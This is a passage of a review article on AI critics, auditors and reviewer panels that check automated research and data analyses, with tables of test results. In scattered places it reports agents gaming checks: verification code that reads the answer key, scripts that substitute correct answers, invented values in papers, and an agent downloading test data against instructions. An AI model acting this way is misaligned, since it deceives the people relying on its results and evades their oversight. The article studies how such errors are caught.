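Girshovitz and colleagues stress that none of ARA's 42 intervals reversed the direction of an effect, an error that could make a harmful treatment look beneficial. But the single script made this error only once in 54 intervals, and at that rate ARA would have had a nearly even chance of producing 42 intervals without it. ARA's intervals also included zero in nine cases where the reference interval did not. The researchers see this as caution, but a less precise analysis would have the same result.

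The simulated attacks seem to have contributed little to getting scripts to work. On explicit questions, the number of scripts with no usable output fell from 14 to 9 after the audit and stayed at 9 after the simulated tests. On vague questions, it fell from 19 to 12, then to 11. These counts measure only whether a script produced a result, so the attacks may still have helped catch false assumptions. Comparing scripts that passed the simulated tests with scripts that ran out of attempts would be more informative, but Girshovitz and colleagues leave that to future work.

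### Warnings and false alarms

ARA explained some of its missing answers. It reported that the data lacked a necessary instrument, cut-off or control variable, or it described a result as an association instead of a causal effect. A researcher can act on such a warning, whereas a wrong number with a narrow interval gives no reason to look further. Other missing answers were ordinary software failures, which are visible but provide no information about causation.

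The paper does not report how many warnings there were or what share were false alarms, and Girshovitz and colleagues say that experts must review each one. Some false alarms are likely. Sawarni and colleagues chose published studies with a clear and defensible design, and supplied data on which the reference analysis runs. A warning that the data lacked a necessary instrument was therefore either mistaken or about a different design. Other warnings may have been right, since even a published design can rest on a false assumption. But each false alarm takes an expert's time and may lead a researcher to abandon a real effect.

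In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) measured both kinds of error in single agents without a critic. They simulated the data, so they knew which causal questions the data could not answer. The percentages below are out of all questions that had no valid answer or that the agent declined to answer.

| Model | Answered when it should have declined: realistic exam | Hard exam | Declined when it should have answered: realistic exam | Hard exam |
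|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.9% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.6% | 30.8% | 0.0% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.8% | 10.5% | 5.7% | 16.8% |

GPT-6 Astra almost eliminated both errors, which suggests that a strong model may not need a critic for this judgment. But each question came with a story that described the causal structure, including any hidden variables. An agent only had to work out what followed from the story, whereas in real research nobody provides a list of the hidden confounders.

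*A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues at Netflix, 2026) provides better evidence that a critic's warnings can track real errors. Its critic grades estimates using standard diagnostics, such as whether the data contain enough similar people with and without the treatment. On 231 simulated datasets, the critic rejected 39 estimates, which had larger errors and less reliable intervals than the 192 it passed. The researchers did not test whether fixed cut-offs on the same diagnostics would have done as well. Their method also assumes no unmeasured confounding, so these diagnostics would not reveal the shift-work problem.

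An agent can make fewer silent errors without failing to answer more often. Yan and colleagues built RADAR, which checks an agent's operations against the data as the agent works. For example, it rejects a search for "United States" if the complete list of values in that column contains only "USA" and "Canada". Across 1,054 tasks, RADAR made 289 silent errors and failed to deliver an answer 24 times, while DS-STAR made 405 silent errors and failed to deliver an answer 84 times. Unlike the contents of a column, the truth of a causal assumption usually cannot be determined from the data.

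### Simulated attacks and verbal objections

If a critic only suggests shift work as an explanation, the judge has to guess how much it matters. A simulation can show how large the bias would be. With the confounder in the last row of the table, 18 of the 23 points are bias. But that number depends on how strong the simulation's author made the confounder. ARA tests how a script behaves when an assumption fails, not whether the assumption fails in the real data, so a script could pass every simulated attack and still give a badly biased estimate on a real survey.

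Sensitivity analysis makes the objection more precise by calculating how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away a result. If shift work raises the risk of depression by 30 points, it can account for the whole 23-point gap only if about 88% of night-time users work shifts, compared with 12% of non-users. Someone who knows the workforce can judge whether that is plausible. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) applies this reasoning to an estimate of the effect of minimum wages and concludes that a critic must identify a plausible omitted variable that is about as strong as regional differences and biases the estimate in the right direction.

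Detecting bias in the real data requires tests on that data. *A systematic approach to improving the reliability and scale of evidence* (2018) describes such tests for comparisons of depression treatments in health records. The researchers chose 52 outcomes that no depression treatment should cause, such as ingrown nails. If an analysis finds that one treatment raises the risk of ingrown nails more than another, the comparison is probably biased. The researchers also added simulated cases of these outcomes to the real records, which created 156 more tests with known effects and preserved the measured confounding.

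Girshovitz and colleagues designed ARA partly for confidential medical records that outside AI systems may not access, so its agents could not always run such tests themselves. But the agents could include the tests in the script, and a hospital could run them on its own records before trusting the estimate.

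## AutoResearchClaw and other systems that put results before a panel of agents

ARA tests an analysis script before anyone runs it on real data. Other systems have several agents review the results after the analysis has run. Three of these appeared in the first half of 2026. AutoResearchClaw runs whole research projects, Just Furnish Context (JFC) analyzes particle-physics data, and a commercial system that its builders call a "team of rivals" does financial analysis. Of the three, only AutoResearchClaw assigns an agent to argue for the findings, and only its builders measured the effect of removing the debate.

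### How AutoResearchClaw reaches a verdict

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 23-stage process that turns a research idea into a finished paper. Most of its test topics are machine learning questions, such as which of several clustering methods works best.

After a literature search, three agents debate what to test. An Innovator proposes bold hypotheses, a Pragmatist checks whether they can be tested with the available time and hardware, and a Contrarian looks for weaknesses and confounders. A synthesizer turns the discussion into two to four hypotheses that an experiment could refute. Other agents then write the code, run the experiments and fix the code when it fails.

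A second panel examines the results. An Optimist argues for the strong findings, a Skeptic challenges their statistical significance and raises possible confounders, and a Methodologist checks for leakage and reproducibility. The synthesizer then separates the supported claims from the unsupported ones. The Optimist's role resembles that of the Defender in CoDaS, but only the panels for some fields include it. The particle physics panel consists of a Model-Builder, a Phenomenologist and an Experimentalist, none of whom is assigned to defend the findings. Liu and colleagues say that the agents critique one another, but they don't say for how many rounds or whether the agents can run code on the data.

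In the next stage, the system proceeds to writing if the evidence supports the hypothesis, refines the experiment if the results are weak but the direction seems sound, or changes direction if the approach is fundamentally flawed. After a refinement, it reruns the experiment and the panel reconvenes. The published algorithm allows up to ten rounds for each set of hypotheses and at most two sets.

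Stopping at the first good result raises the false positive rate, a problem that POPPER's e-values address. If AutoResearchClaw tested fresh data in each round and proceeded at the first p-value below 0.05, it would report a nonexistent effect 40% of the time within ten rounds and 64% of the time within twenty. The Skeptic can question the latest p-value, but the algorithm does not correct for the number of rounds.

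In a later deterministic check, fixed code compares the draft with a registry of every value the experiments produced, which the writing agent cannot alter. The code rejects the draft if its abstract, experiments or results section contains a number that is not in the registry. This check shows that the system measured a number, but not that the number supports the paper's claim.

### What changed without the debate

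Liu and colleagues tested the full system and five reduced versions on ten machine-learning topics, without human help. They ran each version three times per topic, for a total of 180 runs, and kept the best-scoring paper.

| Version | Papers completed | Average quality (1 to 10) | Accepted (5 or higher) | Invented values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 5.62 | 3 of 10 | No |
| No debate | 10 of 10 | 4.25 | 1 of 10 | No |
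| No verification | 10 of 10 | 5.48 | 5 of 10 | Yes |
| No code repair | 6 of 10 | 4.83 | 1 of 6 | No |
| No lessons from earlier runs | 9 of 10 | 5.14 | 2 of 10 | No |
| No debate or code repair | 4 of 10 | 3.47 | 0 of 4 | No |

Removing the debate lowered average quality by 1.37 points, the largest drop from removing any single part. Liu and colleagues give a p-value of 0.003 without naming the test. The fall in accepted papers from three to one could easily be due to chance.

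The experiment removed both panels together, so it does not show how much the review of results contributed. Better hypotheses alone might explain the whole gain. No one removed only the Optimist, so there is no evidence on whether a defender helps. In a separate test of panel size, Liu and colleagues found that two agents fell into "a pro/con dynamic" and produced hypotheses that were 23% less varied. This is evidence against using only a critic and a defender to generate ideas, but the test did not measure how well such a pair judges results.

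The debate also uses computation that the system could have spent on other things, such as extra runs. In a separate set of single runs on the same number of topics, the full system averaged 4.03 on the eight papers counted as valid. Keeping the best of three runs gave 5.62, so extra attempts may help at least as much as the debate.

A language model scored the papers. In the one case that Liu and colleagues describe in detail, the score came from the pipeline's own quality gate. If the scores for the full and reduced versions also came from that gate, the system scored its own papers.

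The scores were also a poor guide to whether the results were real. Without verification, average quality fell by only 0.14 points and the number of accepted papers rose from three to five. The researchers checked those five by hand and found that three contained values no experiment had produced. A judge that overlooks invented results might also give papers higher scores because the debate made them sound more careful. A better test would plant known errors in the results and count how many each version of the system reported as findings.

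On one topic, neither safeguard stopped a faulty study. The study compared eight forms of cross-validation, which estimates a model's accuracy by repeatedly setting aside part of the data. The measured bias and variance were exactly zero for all eight, so the comparison was meaningless. The zeros passed verification because they were real measurements. An automatic checker had warned that the conditions were identical, but the run continued. The paper scored 4.0. Liu and colleagues do not report how the Skeptic or the Methodologist interpreted the zeros.

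The same topic scored 8.0 with scripted human guidance, which included an instruction to check that the methods gave different results. A rule that halted the run at the checker's warning would also have stopped the faulty paper, without any debate.

### Tests against other systems

Liu and colleagues also compared AutoResearchClaw with AI Scientist v2, an earlier system in which one agent analyzes the results, using the same underlying model for both. Over 25 topics, AutoResearchClaw scored 0.596 without human help and AI Scientist v2 scored 0.419. For the analysis of results, the scores were 0.442 and 0.261. Liu and colleagues credit the debate and the registry, but the systems differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show the effect of either one.

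Another evaluation reversed this ranking. In *One Reflection Is Not Enough*, Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026) ran both systems on 12 topics from the same benchmark and had a language model score the output without knowing which system produced it. AutoResearchClaw scored 24.8 out of 100 and AI Scientist v2 scored 48.2. AutoResearchClaw obtained usable measurements on only five topics, and any topic without a paper counted as zero. Ma and colleagues built a competing system, SAGE, and attribute two of AutoResearchClaw's failures to technical faults unrelated to its method.

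*ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave several systems a project on decoding movement from brain recordings. AutoResearchClaw scored 21.4, while Codex, a general-purpose coding agent on the same model, scored 45.0. AutoResearchClaw failed at the same stage in both of its runs, first because of a missing software import and then because of a misidentified dataset. These failures provide little evidence about how well its debate works, because the panel had no results to review.

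SAGE, which runs on AutoResearchClaw's code, protects weak results without a defender. After a disappointing experiment, one agent proposes several explanations, a critic scores their severity, and a fixed rule selects the remedy. If another model judges with at least 60% confidence that the experiment produced valid data, the rule selects refinement instead of letting SAGE abandon the hypothesis. SAGE obtained usable measurements on 11 of the 12 topics, but that figure reflects its whole recovery process, not this rule alone.

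### A physics panel whose objections are binding

Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, modelled JFC's reviews on those of large physics collaborations. The reviewers have different information and grade each objection A (blocking), B (important) or C (minor).

Moreno and colleagues give the physics reviewer only the original request and the written analysis, withholding the methodology, the checklists and earlier reviews so that it judges the work as an outside referee would. The critical reviewer checks the analysis against the methodology line by line. A constructive reviewer suggests improvements and points out strengths, but is not assigned to answer objections.

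A plot validator applies programmed tests to the figures and numbers. Some failures, such as an efficiency above 100% or a fit that did not converge, automatically count as blocking. An arbiter can dismiss other objections or add its own, but it may not downgrade these failures. It then passes the analysis, sends it back or refers it to a person. If it sends the analysis back, the agents must deal with every blocking objection before continuing.

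JFC also uses blinding, a standard precaution in physics. Analysts hide the data that would contain the signal until they have settled on a method, so the result cannot influence their choices. JFC's agents work first with expected data and then with a random 10% of the real data. A person must approve the analysis before the agents see the rest. Blinding limits analytic flexibility without any argument between agents.

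It did not eliminate the problem. In a Higgs boson analysis, the first fit to the full data gave a signal strength of 0.34 ± 1.20, where standard theory predicts 1. The agent then replaced an assumed background level with a measurement it had already made but not used, which changed the result to 1.20 ± 1.13. The change was reasonable, and the shift is small relative to the uncertainty. But the agent made the change after seeing an unexpectedly low result, which blinding is meant to prevent.

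The panel did catch a serious overstatement in a draft on the structure of particle jets, which claimed that the data ruled out standard simulation programs "at high significance". The panel traced this to an oversimplified treatment of correlated uncertainties, and the final version dropped the claim. Other errors remained. Moreno and colleagues compared nine measured values with published ones. Eight were within two standard deviations, but the width of the Z boson was 3.4 standard deviations below the published value. The agents identified a likely cause in their report but had not fully corrected it. Moreno and colleagues call this habit of diagnosing a problem without fixing it the most characteristic feature of the agents' work.

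These examples come from the builders, not from a controlled test. The builders chose the make-up of the panel by judgment and did not run the analyses without the panel, so nobody knows how many errors it catches or how many sound results it delays.

### The team of rivals

Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe a system from their company, Isotopes AI, in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*. A planner states in advance what an acceptable answer must contain, and the user approves the plan. Other agents write and run the code. Separate critics then examine the code, the charts and the final output, and any of them can veto the work and force another attempt. The critics run on models from different providers than the agents whose work they check, to reduce the risk that both overlook the same error.

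Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report a 92.1% success rate over 522 sessions with users.

| Outcome | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Critics approved the first attempt | 130 |
| Code critic forced a successful retry | 337 |
| Chart critic forced a successful retry | 7 |
| Output critic forced a successful retry | 7 |
| User rejected the result | 41 |

"Success" here means the user did not reject the result. Nobody checked the answers independently, so a wrong total that the user failed to notice counts as a success.

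The baseline is even weaker. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues say that the critics cut the error rate from 75% to 7.9%, but the 75% is the share of sessions in which the critics demanded changes or the user rejected the result. That share is an error rate only if every objection was correct. A critic that rejected every first attempt would raise it to 100% and make the improvement look larger. They acknowledge that they could not measure how often critics rejected valid work. They suggest that retries correct such mistakes, but in Meta's data-cleaning experiments, false objections sometimes led agents to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

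The only direct comparison used one task, matching nine invoices against an expense report to find a $40 discrepancy. A single agent succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and the full system in 18 of 20. The gap could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.14), and the systems differed in more than their critics. When asked to verify five correct answers, the single agent changed three of them to wrong ones.

In a longer account of an invoice task, the code critic caught missing invoice numbers, dates and amounts. These catches were useful, but a few lines of code can also detect an empty field. Retries used 38.6% of the computing credits in the sessions that needed them.

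Vijayaraghavan and colleagues attribute the 41 rejected results to ambiguous requests, personal preferences and unusual cases such as a company's fiscal-year boundaries. The critics lacked the information they needed in all of these cases. Critics also lack the information to catch an unmeasured confounder, but a user is much less likely to notice it and reject the result.

### Vetoes, replies and access to the data

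| | AutoResearchClaw | JFC | Team of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block a result | The decision stage, or fixed code that finds an unmatched number | The arbiter, the plot validator's automatic failures, or a person before full unblinding | Any critic, or the user |
| Who can reply to an objection | The other panel members, including the Optimist | Nobody; the agents revise the work and the arbiter can dismiss an objection | Nobody; the agents try again |
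| What reviewers see | Experimental results; access to the underlying data not specified | Mainly the written analysis and figures; the plot validator also runs tests | Code and summaries, not the full dataset |
| What ends the argument | The synthesizer's assessment, followed by the decision to proceed, refine or change direction | The arbiter's pass, or referral to a person | Approval by all critics, or referral to the user after repeated failures |
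| Evidence for the reviewers | Experiment that removed both debate panels together | Builders' examples | Users' reactions and one small comparison |

A critic that sees only summaries can miss faults in the data, such as missing answers that a clinic entered as zeros. *CMIP-Forge* (2026) partly addresses this problem in climate research by giving reviewers the code, the figures, and statistics recorded while the code ran. It instructs them to trust those statistics over assumptions about the data. The analyst revises the work until the panel passes it.

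*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, warns that a panel's agreement also needs an external check. JFC had such a check for the width of the Z boson, which physicists had already measured, but not for its new measurement of particle jets. Moreno and colleagues therefore present the jet measurement as a candidate for others to verify.

An analyst can reply to objections without a permanent defender. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), a review agent compares the analysis script with the raw data and grades its objections as blocking, major or minor. It raised five blocking objections and about 40 major ones, and the researchers had each one resolved or rebutted in writing before they reported any results. This lets the analyst concede sound objections and contest unsound ones, whereas an assigned defender has to argue against both.

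## AI checkers tested on planted errors and against human reviewers

The critics in JFC and the team of rivals raised many objections, but nobody knew how many were right. In November 2026, a widely shared post announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 "major errors" in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at a few entries on papers he knew. In one entry, Claude faulted a paper for saying that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the statement was generous but supported by evidence, and Claude's proposed correction relied on a calibration that specialists generally avoid. Durrett concluded that many of the "errors" were the AI's own. To count the AI's mistakes, experts would have to check all 872 entries, and they still would not know how many real errors Claude had missed.

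Planted errors let researchers count both misses and false alarms. They change something in a piece of work, such as a digit or a conclusion, and give it to a checker. Each planted error that the checker fails to report is a miss. Objections to an unaltered copy are false alarms, unless the original contained a real mistake that nobody had noticed. The method is limited to errors that researchers can think of and write into a document. An altered percentage is easy to plant, but a hidden confounder requires simulated data of the kind ARA generates.

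### Auditors with and without the research record

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system, built mainly at Stanford University, that saves every step of its work, including code, outputs and the agents' notes. Separate audit agents can search this record and rerun parts of the analysis, so they can base their criticisms on evidence from the work itself.

To test an audit agent running on GPT-5.6-Sol, the researchers took 50 claims from a project on classifying variable stars and altered 25 to make the results look better than they were. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. The agent's average F1 for identifying the false claims was 0.965, which amounts to slightly fewer than two mistakes per 50 claims. If all the mistakes were misses, the agent caught about 93% of the altered claims. If all were false alarms, it caught every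 altered claim and wrongly flagged about two sound ones.

When the auditor had only the final report, its F1 fell to 0.268. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.667. An F1 of 0.268 means that the auditor found roughly four to eight of the 25 false claims, depending on how many sound claims it also flagged. A critic can do little from the write-up alone, because a report with a changed number can read just as well as the original.

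The auditors did worse on the same test with two other systems, Kosmos and a general coding agent, whose records were less organized. One altered claim put the share of stars with data in a particular colour band at 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors caught it, because the summary they consulted pointed to another file for the true value instead of stating it. Another report had an alteration that is more serious for anyone worried about false findings, the removal of a warning that the coding agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors of that report missed the change.

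Queen and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment tests whether a claim matches the record. If an agent computes a confounded association correctly and reports it accurately, the claim matches the record, so there is nothing for this kind of audit to find.

Audit agents can do more when a scientist directs them. In a project on immune cells, DiscoveryAgent reported that genes at busy points in the regulatory network were more often classed as possible drug targets. The original analysis had not considered how much each gene had been studied, which is a confounder because well-studied genes collect more labels of every kind. When the scientists used audit agents to repeat the analysis and adjust for this, the association weakened and held for only one class of drug. The adjustment was possible because databases record how thoroughly each gene has been annotated.

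In a second experiment, eight people each had an hour to find errors in a paper from DiscoveryAgent's work on proteins. The researchers had altered the paper so that it misrepresented the code or the logs.

| | Paper and code only | Paper, code, full record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Problems reported | 21 | 33 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |

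The difference is large, but the 14-to-1 ratio depends on a single match in the first group, and one more would have halved it. The second group received the full record as well as the agent, so the agent may not account for the whole difference. Of the second group's 33 reports, 19 matched no planted error. Some of those 19 may have described real faults that nobody planted, so they do not give a false-alarm rate.

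In one session, the audit agent flagged a statistical inconsistency, and the reviewer pointed to a figure that supported the paper. The agent recognized that the two numbers measured different things and withdrew the objection. The reviewer was doing the defender's job by contesting the objection with evidence, and only because it seemed wrong. In another audit, the agent found a real leak by tracing some of DiscoveryAgent's predictions to test data that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded against instructions. The researchers returned to an earlier checkpoint and reran the work.

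### Data with nothing to find

The reverse test gives a system data that contain no real pattern and checks whether it reports one anyway. Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *OpenScientist*, included such a negative control when they evaluated an open-source system that analyzes medical data. They tested the system on a real dataset about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and on randomized data. They report that OpenScientist distinguished the real signal from the randomized data, and that the hypotheses it generated from the real data held up in an outside group of patients.

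That is better than Claude did in Kucharski's session with simulated noise, but one successful control is modest evidence. A system that fails on one in three randomized datasets would still pass a single test two times out of three. Gunsilius and colleagues needed 100 simulated trials to establish their false-positive rates. Randomized data, like the shuffled columns in the POPPER tests, also contain no confounded associations, so this control cannot show whether the system would catch one.

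### Which planted errors AI reviewers catch

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They gave each reviewer a clean copy of every paper and three altered copies. Each altered copy generally contained one error of each of four types: a misrepresented citation, a wrong number, faulty mathematics, and a general problem such as an abstract that contradicts the results. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant.

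The table shows the percentage of planted errors that four of the twelve systems found in the astrophysics papers, when all four had detailed instructions.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, reading only | 20.9 | 79.1 | 55.0 | 58.1 | 53.3 |
| Claude Code (the same model with tools) | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.5, reading only | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 |
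| Skepthical | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 |

Tools helped Claude find errors in numbers and mathematics, which code can check, but not general problems. GPT-5.5 without tools found as many errors as Claude with them, so changing the model mattered as much as adding tools. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, must fetch and read the cited papers, which probably explains its lead on citation errors. That lead disappeared on the machine-learning papers, where GPT-5.5 found 81.1% of all the errors and Skepthical found 76.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

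Most of these reviewers had false-positive rates below 10% on the clean copies, so their scores did not come from objecting to everything. However, mainly other AI models decided which objections were false. Reading alone worked far better here than for Queen's auditors, probably because many of the planted errors contradicted something else in the paper, whereas the altered claims about variable stars mainly contradicted the record.

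AI checkers have improved quickly on tests like this. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, needed a way to check 1,000 papers their AI system had written on the effects of public policies, so they built a benchmark of errors in such papers. The first reasoning models, from about 18 months earlier, found around 30% of the errors. In February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

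The 99% detection rate applies to papers with one error each. Models found a smaller share of the errors when a paper had several, as most flawed drafts probably do. The models' stated confidence was also too unreliable to show when a human could skip the review. The researchers measured precision, the share of objections that were right, on an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so there is no matching false-alarm rate for the 99%.

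*Large Language Models Detected Methodological Errors in Clinical Studies Better Than People* (Gomenyuk, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a test of 15 models on clinical trial papers with 14 types of error. The models found between 53% and 99% of the errors on average, while human reviewers had found about 27%. The report gives no false-alarm rate, and a reviewer that raised every standard objection to a trial would do well on such a test. Two Claude models graded the reviews against a fixed answer key, and another Claude model, Opus 5.5, got the top score.

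### Reading a paper and running its code

The largest trial of agents reviewing agents involved 936 AI agents working as researchers. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors, describes how 35 human-run laboratories let these agents work for 12 weeks. The agents produced 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models, and posted their code and data. Maier (2026) reports the results of the reviews in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

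One laboratory's agents founded a journal that collected 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. The researchers compared its text-only referees' reviews of 16 flawed drafts with their reviews of the corrected versions.

| | Referees objected | Referees did not |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed draft | 11 | 5 |
| Corrected draft | 10 | 6 |

The referees caught 69% of the flaws (first row), but they raised the same objection to 63% of the corrected drafts, so the objection barely helps to distinguish flawed drafts from corrected ones. They judged 17 of the 32 drafts correctly, about as many as random guessing would. The corrected drafts disclosed the limitation, and the referees apparently reacted to its mention. An author who discloses a weakness would therefore fare almost as badly as one who hides it.

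Agents that read the code did better, although on other papers. While the referees were unavailable, the journal's agent editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one, a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Within two minutes of the editor's warning, the agent behind a different paper checked its own work, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and retracted the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from the reported 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

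A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data.

| Referee's label | Criticisms tested | Overturned the main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

The labels were somewhat informative, since major criticisms were more than twice as likely as minor ones to overturn the main conclusion. Still, rejecting the conclusion over every major criticism would have been wrong about half the time, and ignoring minor criticisms would have left some false conclusions in place. Some criticisms that failed to overturn a conclusion may have been right about a smaller point. The scripts could also be wrong, as when POPPER's agent ran a valid test of the wrong question about RAB39A.

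These figures do not give separate detection rates for reading and for running code, because nobody gave the same drafts to both kinds of reviewer. They do support the result from Meta's data-cleaning experiments, where a grounded critic stopped doing harm. Some of the referees' criticisms were fatal and others were harmless, and running code to test them showed which were which.

A result can be reproducible and still be misinterpreted. Agents' audits reproduced every headline number they tested, yet 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result treated it as proof that no effect existed. One group of agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The collapse was an artifact, but an audit that only recomputed the plot from the saved files would have confirmed it.

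### Eight models and the human reviewers' record

In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) tested how well additional AI reviewers catch errors that the first one misses. They had up to eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi, review 1,404 papers that people had already reviewed for six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025.

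Each model's scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as closely as human reviewers agreed with one another. But a panel of eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would. Between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised appeared in none of the panel's eight reviews.

The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of the human reviewers, which limits what averaging can do. If *n* reviewers are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation *r*, their average is as accurate as that of

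*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

independent reviewers. With *r* at 0.3, eight reviewers are worth 2.6 independent ones. A thousand reviewers would be worth only 3.3, because averaging cancels the errors that differ and leaves the shared ones.

Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026) reports that discussion, in which the models read one another's reviews, brought their ratings closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Someone who saw only the final scores would have mistaken the growing agreement for greater certainty. Nine models also acted as the chair who makes the final decision. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when given AI reviews and on 5.8% when given human reviews.

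Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using a more varied set of models, pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed, and discouraging conformity. None restored independent judgment while also improving the panel's scores. This raises doubts about designs such as the team of rivals, whose critics run on other companies' models so that their mistakes will differ. There is still some reason to use other models, since Tanveer found that a reviewer from another model family rejected far fewer correct answers than a model reviewing its own work.

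These comparisons measure how closely the models match human opinion, not whether they are right. A conference can reject a good paper, and the count of missed weaknesses leaves out valid points that the models raised and people overlooked. Human reviewers also miss a lot, as the 27% in the clinical-trial test suggests, so a second human panel would not have repeated every point the first one made either.

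King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that ChatGPT was one of the judges and that AI models reason in similar ways. If models miss the same problems, an AI judge will not mark down an AI review for missing them. The editors who also judged the reviews had not studied the papers as closely as a referee would.

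### What agreement between checkers is worth

Suppose five checkers examine each candidate finding, and each misses 30% of the false ones. If they miss independently, the chance that all five miss a given false finding is 0.3^5, or 0.24%. If they always miss the same ones, the chance is 30%. Out of 1,000 false findings, all five would miss about 2 in the first case and 300 in the second.

How the judge combines their verdicts also matters.

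| The judge rejects a finding if | Errors missed: independent checkers | Identical checkers | Sound findings rejected: independent checkers | Identical checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any checker objects | 0.2% | 30% | 41% | 10% |
| At least three object | 16% | 30% | 0.9% | 10% |

When one objection is enough to reject a finding, independent checkers catch errors very well but also reject 41% of sound findings. Requiring a majority vote nearly eliminates those false rejections but misses many more errors. Identical checkers give the same result under either rule because they effectively act as one checker.

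Unanimous approval can mean little when the checkers are identical. If half of all candidate findings are sound, the same numbers give a finding approved by one checker a 75% chance of being sound. Approval by five independent checkers raises that chance to 99.6%, but approval by five identical checkers leaves it at 75%.

In real panels, the errors that checkers miss partly overlap, and even partial overlap removes most of the benefit of adding checkers. Suppose that 20% of errors are invisible to every checker and that each checker independently misses one in eight of the rest, so that each again misses 30% in all. Two checkers together miss 21% of errors, and five miss 20%. Nearly all the improvement comes from the second checker, and adding more cannot bring the figure below 20%.

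Models miss some of the same problems partly because they learn from much the same material. If most published studies of phones and mood adjust for age and sex but ignore shift work, models trained on those studies may all suggest adjusting for age and sex and miss shift work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree 33% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

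Different models can also share a bias in which parts of a paper they criticize. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports that almost all models take more than half of their criticisms from appendix material, compared with 8.4% for human reviewers in earlier years. The share in recent human reviews has risen to 27.6%, probably because reviewers now ask AI for help, which makes human reviews a less independent check on AI reviews.

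Shared training is one cause, but models also often fail together because a question is hard for all of them. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, analyzed 27,842 questions and found that most of the agreement between models disappeared once the analysis allowed for how hard each question was. Difficulty does not easily explain the result of Wei and colleagues, since the human reviewers faced the same papers and their errors were less correlated. The cause makes little difference for a judge, because an error that every checker misses gets through either way.

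AI reviewers can all agree and still be wrong. In Agarwal's (2026) *Refute-or-Promote*, ten reviewers all confirmed a software defect that a single test showed did not exist, and in another case the reviewers all rejected a real defect. A test helps because its result does not depend on what the reviewers learned in training. If a survey did not record working hours, agreement among five reviewers that see only the survey cannot make up for the missing data.

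## Opposite conclusions from the same data, and the judge who must choose

Reviewers that share a blind spot can all approve a false finding. Competent analysts can also reach different answers from the same data without making a mistake. Fa and Culjak produced such a disagreement by giving two agents the same US health survey and telling Agent A to link higher vitamin D to less depression and Agent B to find no link. Both agents measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The last three rows of the table come from the agents' instructions.

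| | Agent A: find a link | Agent B: find none |
|---|---|---|
| Change in PHQ-9 score for each extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D | −0.045 | +0.005 |
| 95% interval | −0.068 to −0.023 | −0.050 to +0.060 |
| Survey weights, which make the sample represent the US population | Used | Left out of the main analysis |
| Participants | Adults with the necessary measurements | A narrower group, such as adults with complete income and education records |
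| Adjustments | Age, sex, race or ethnicity, income, education, body mass index, season and optionally smoking | Age and sex, and optionally race or ethnicity |

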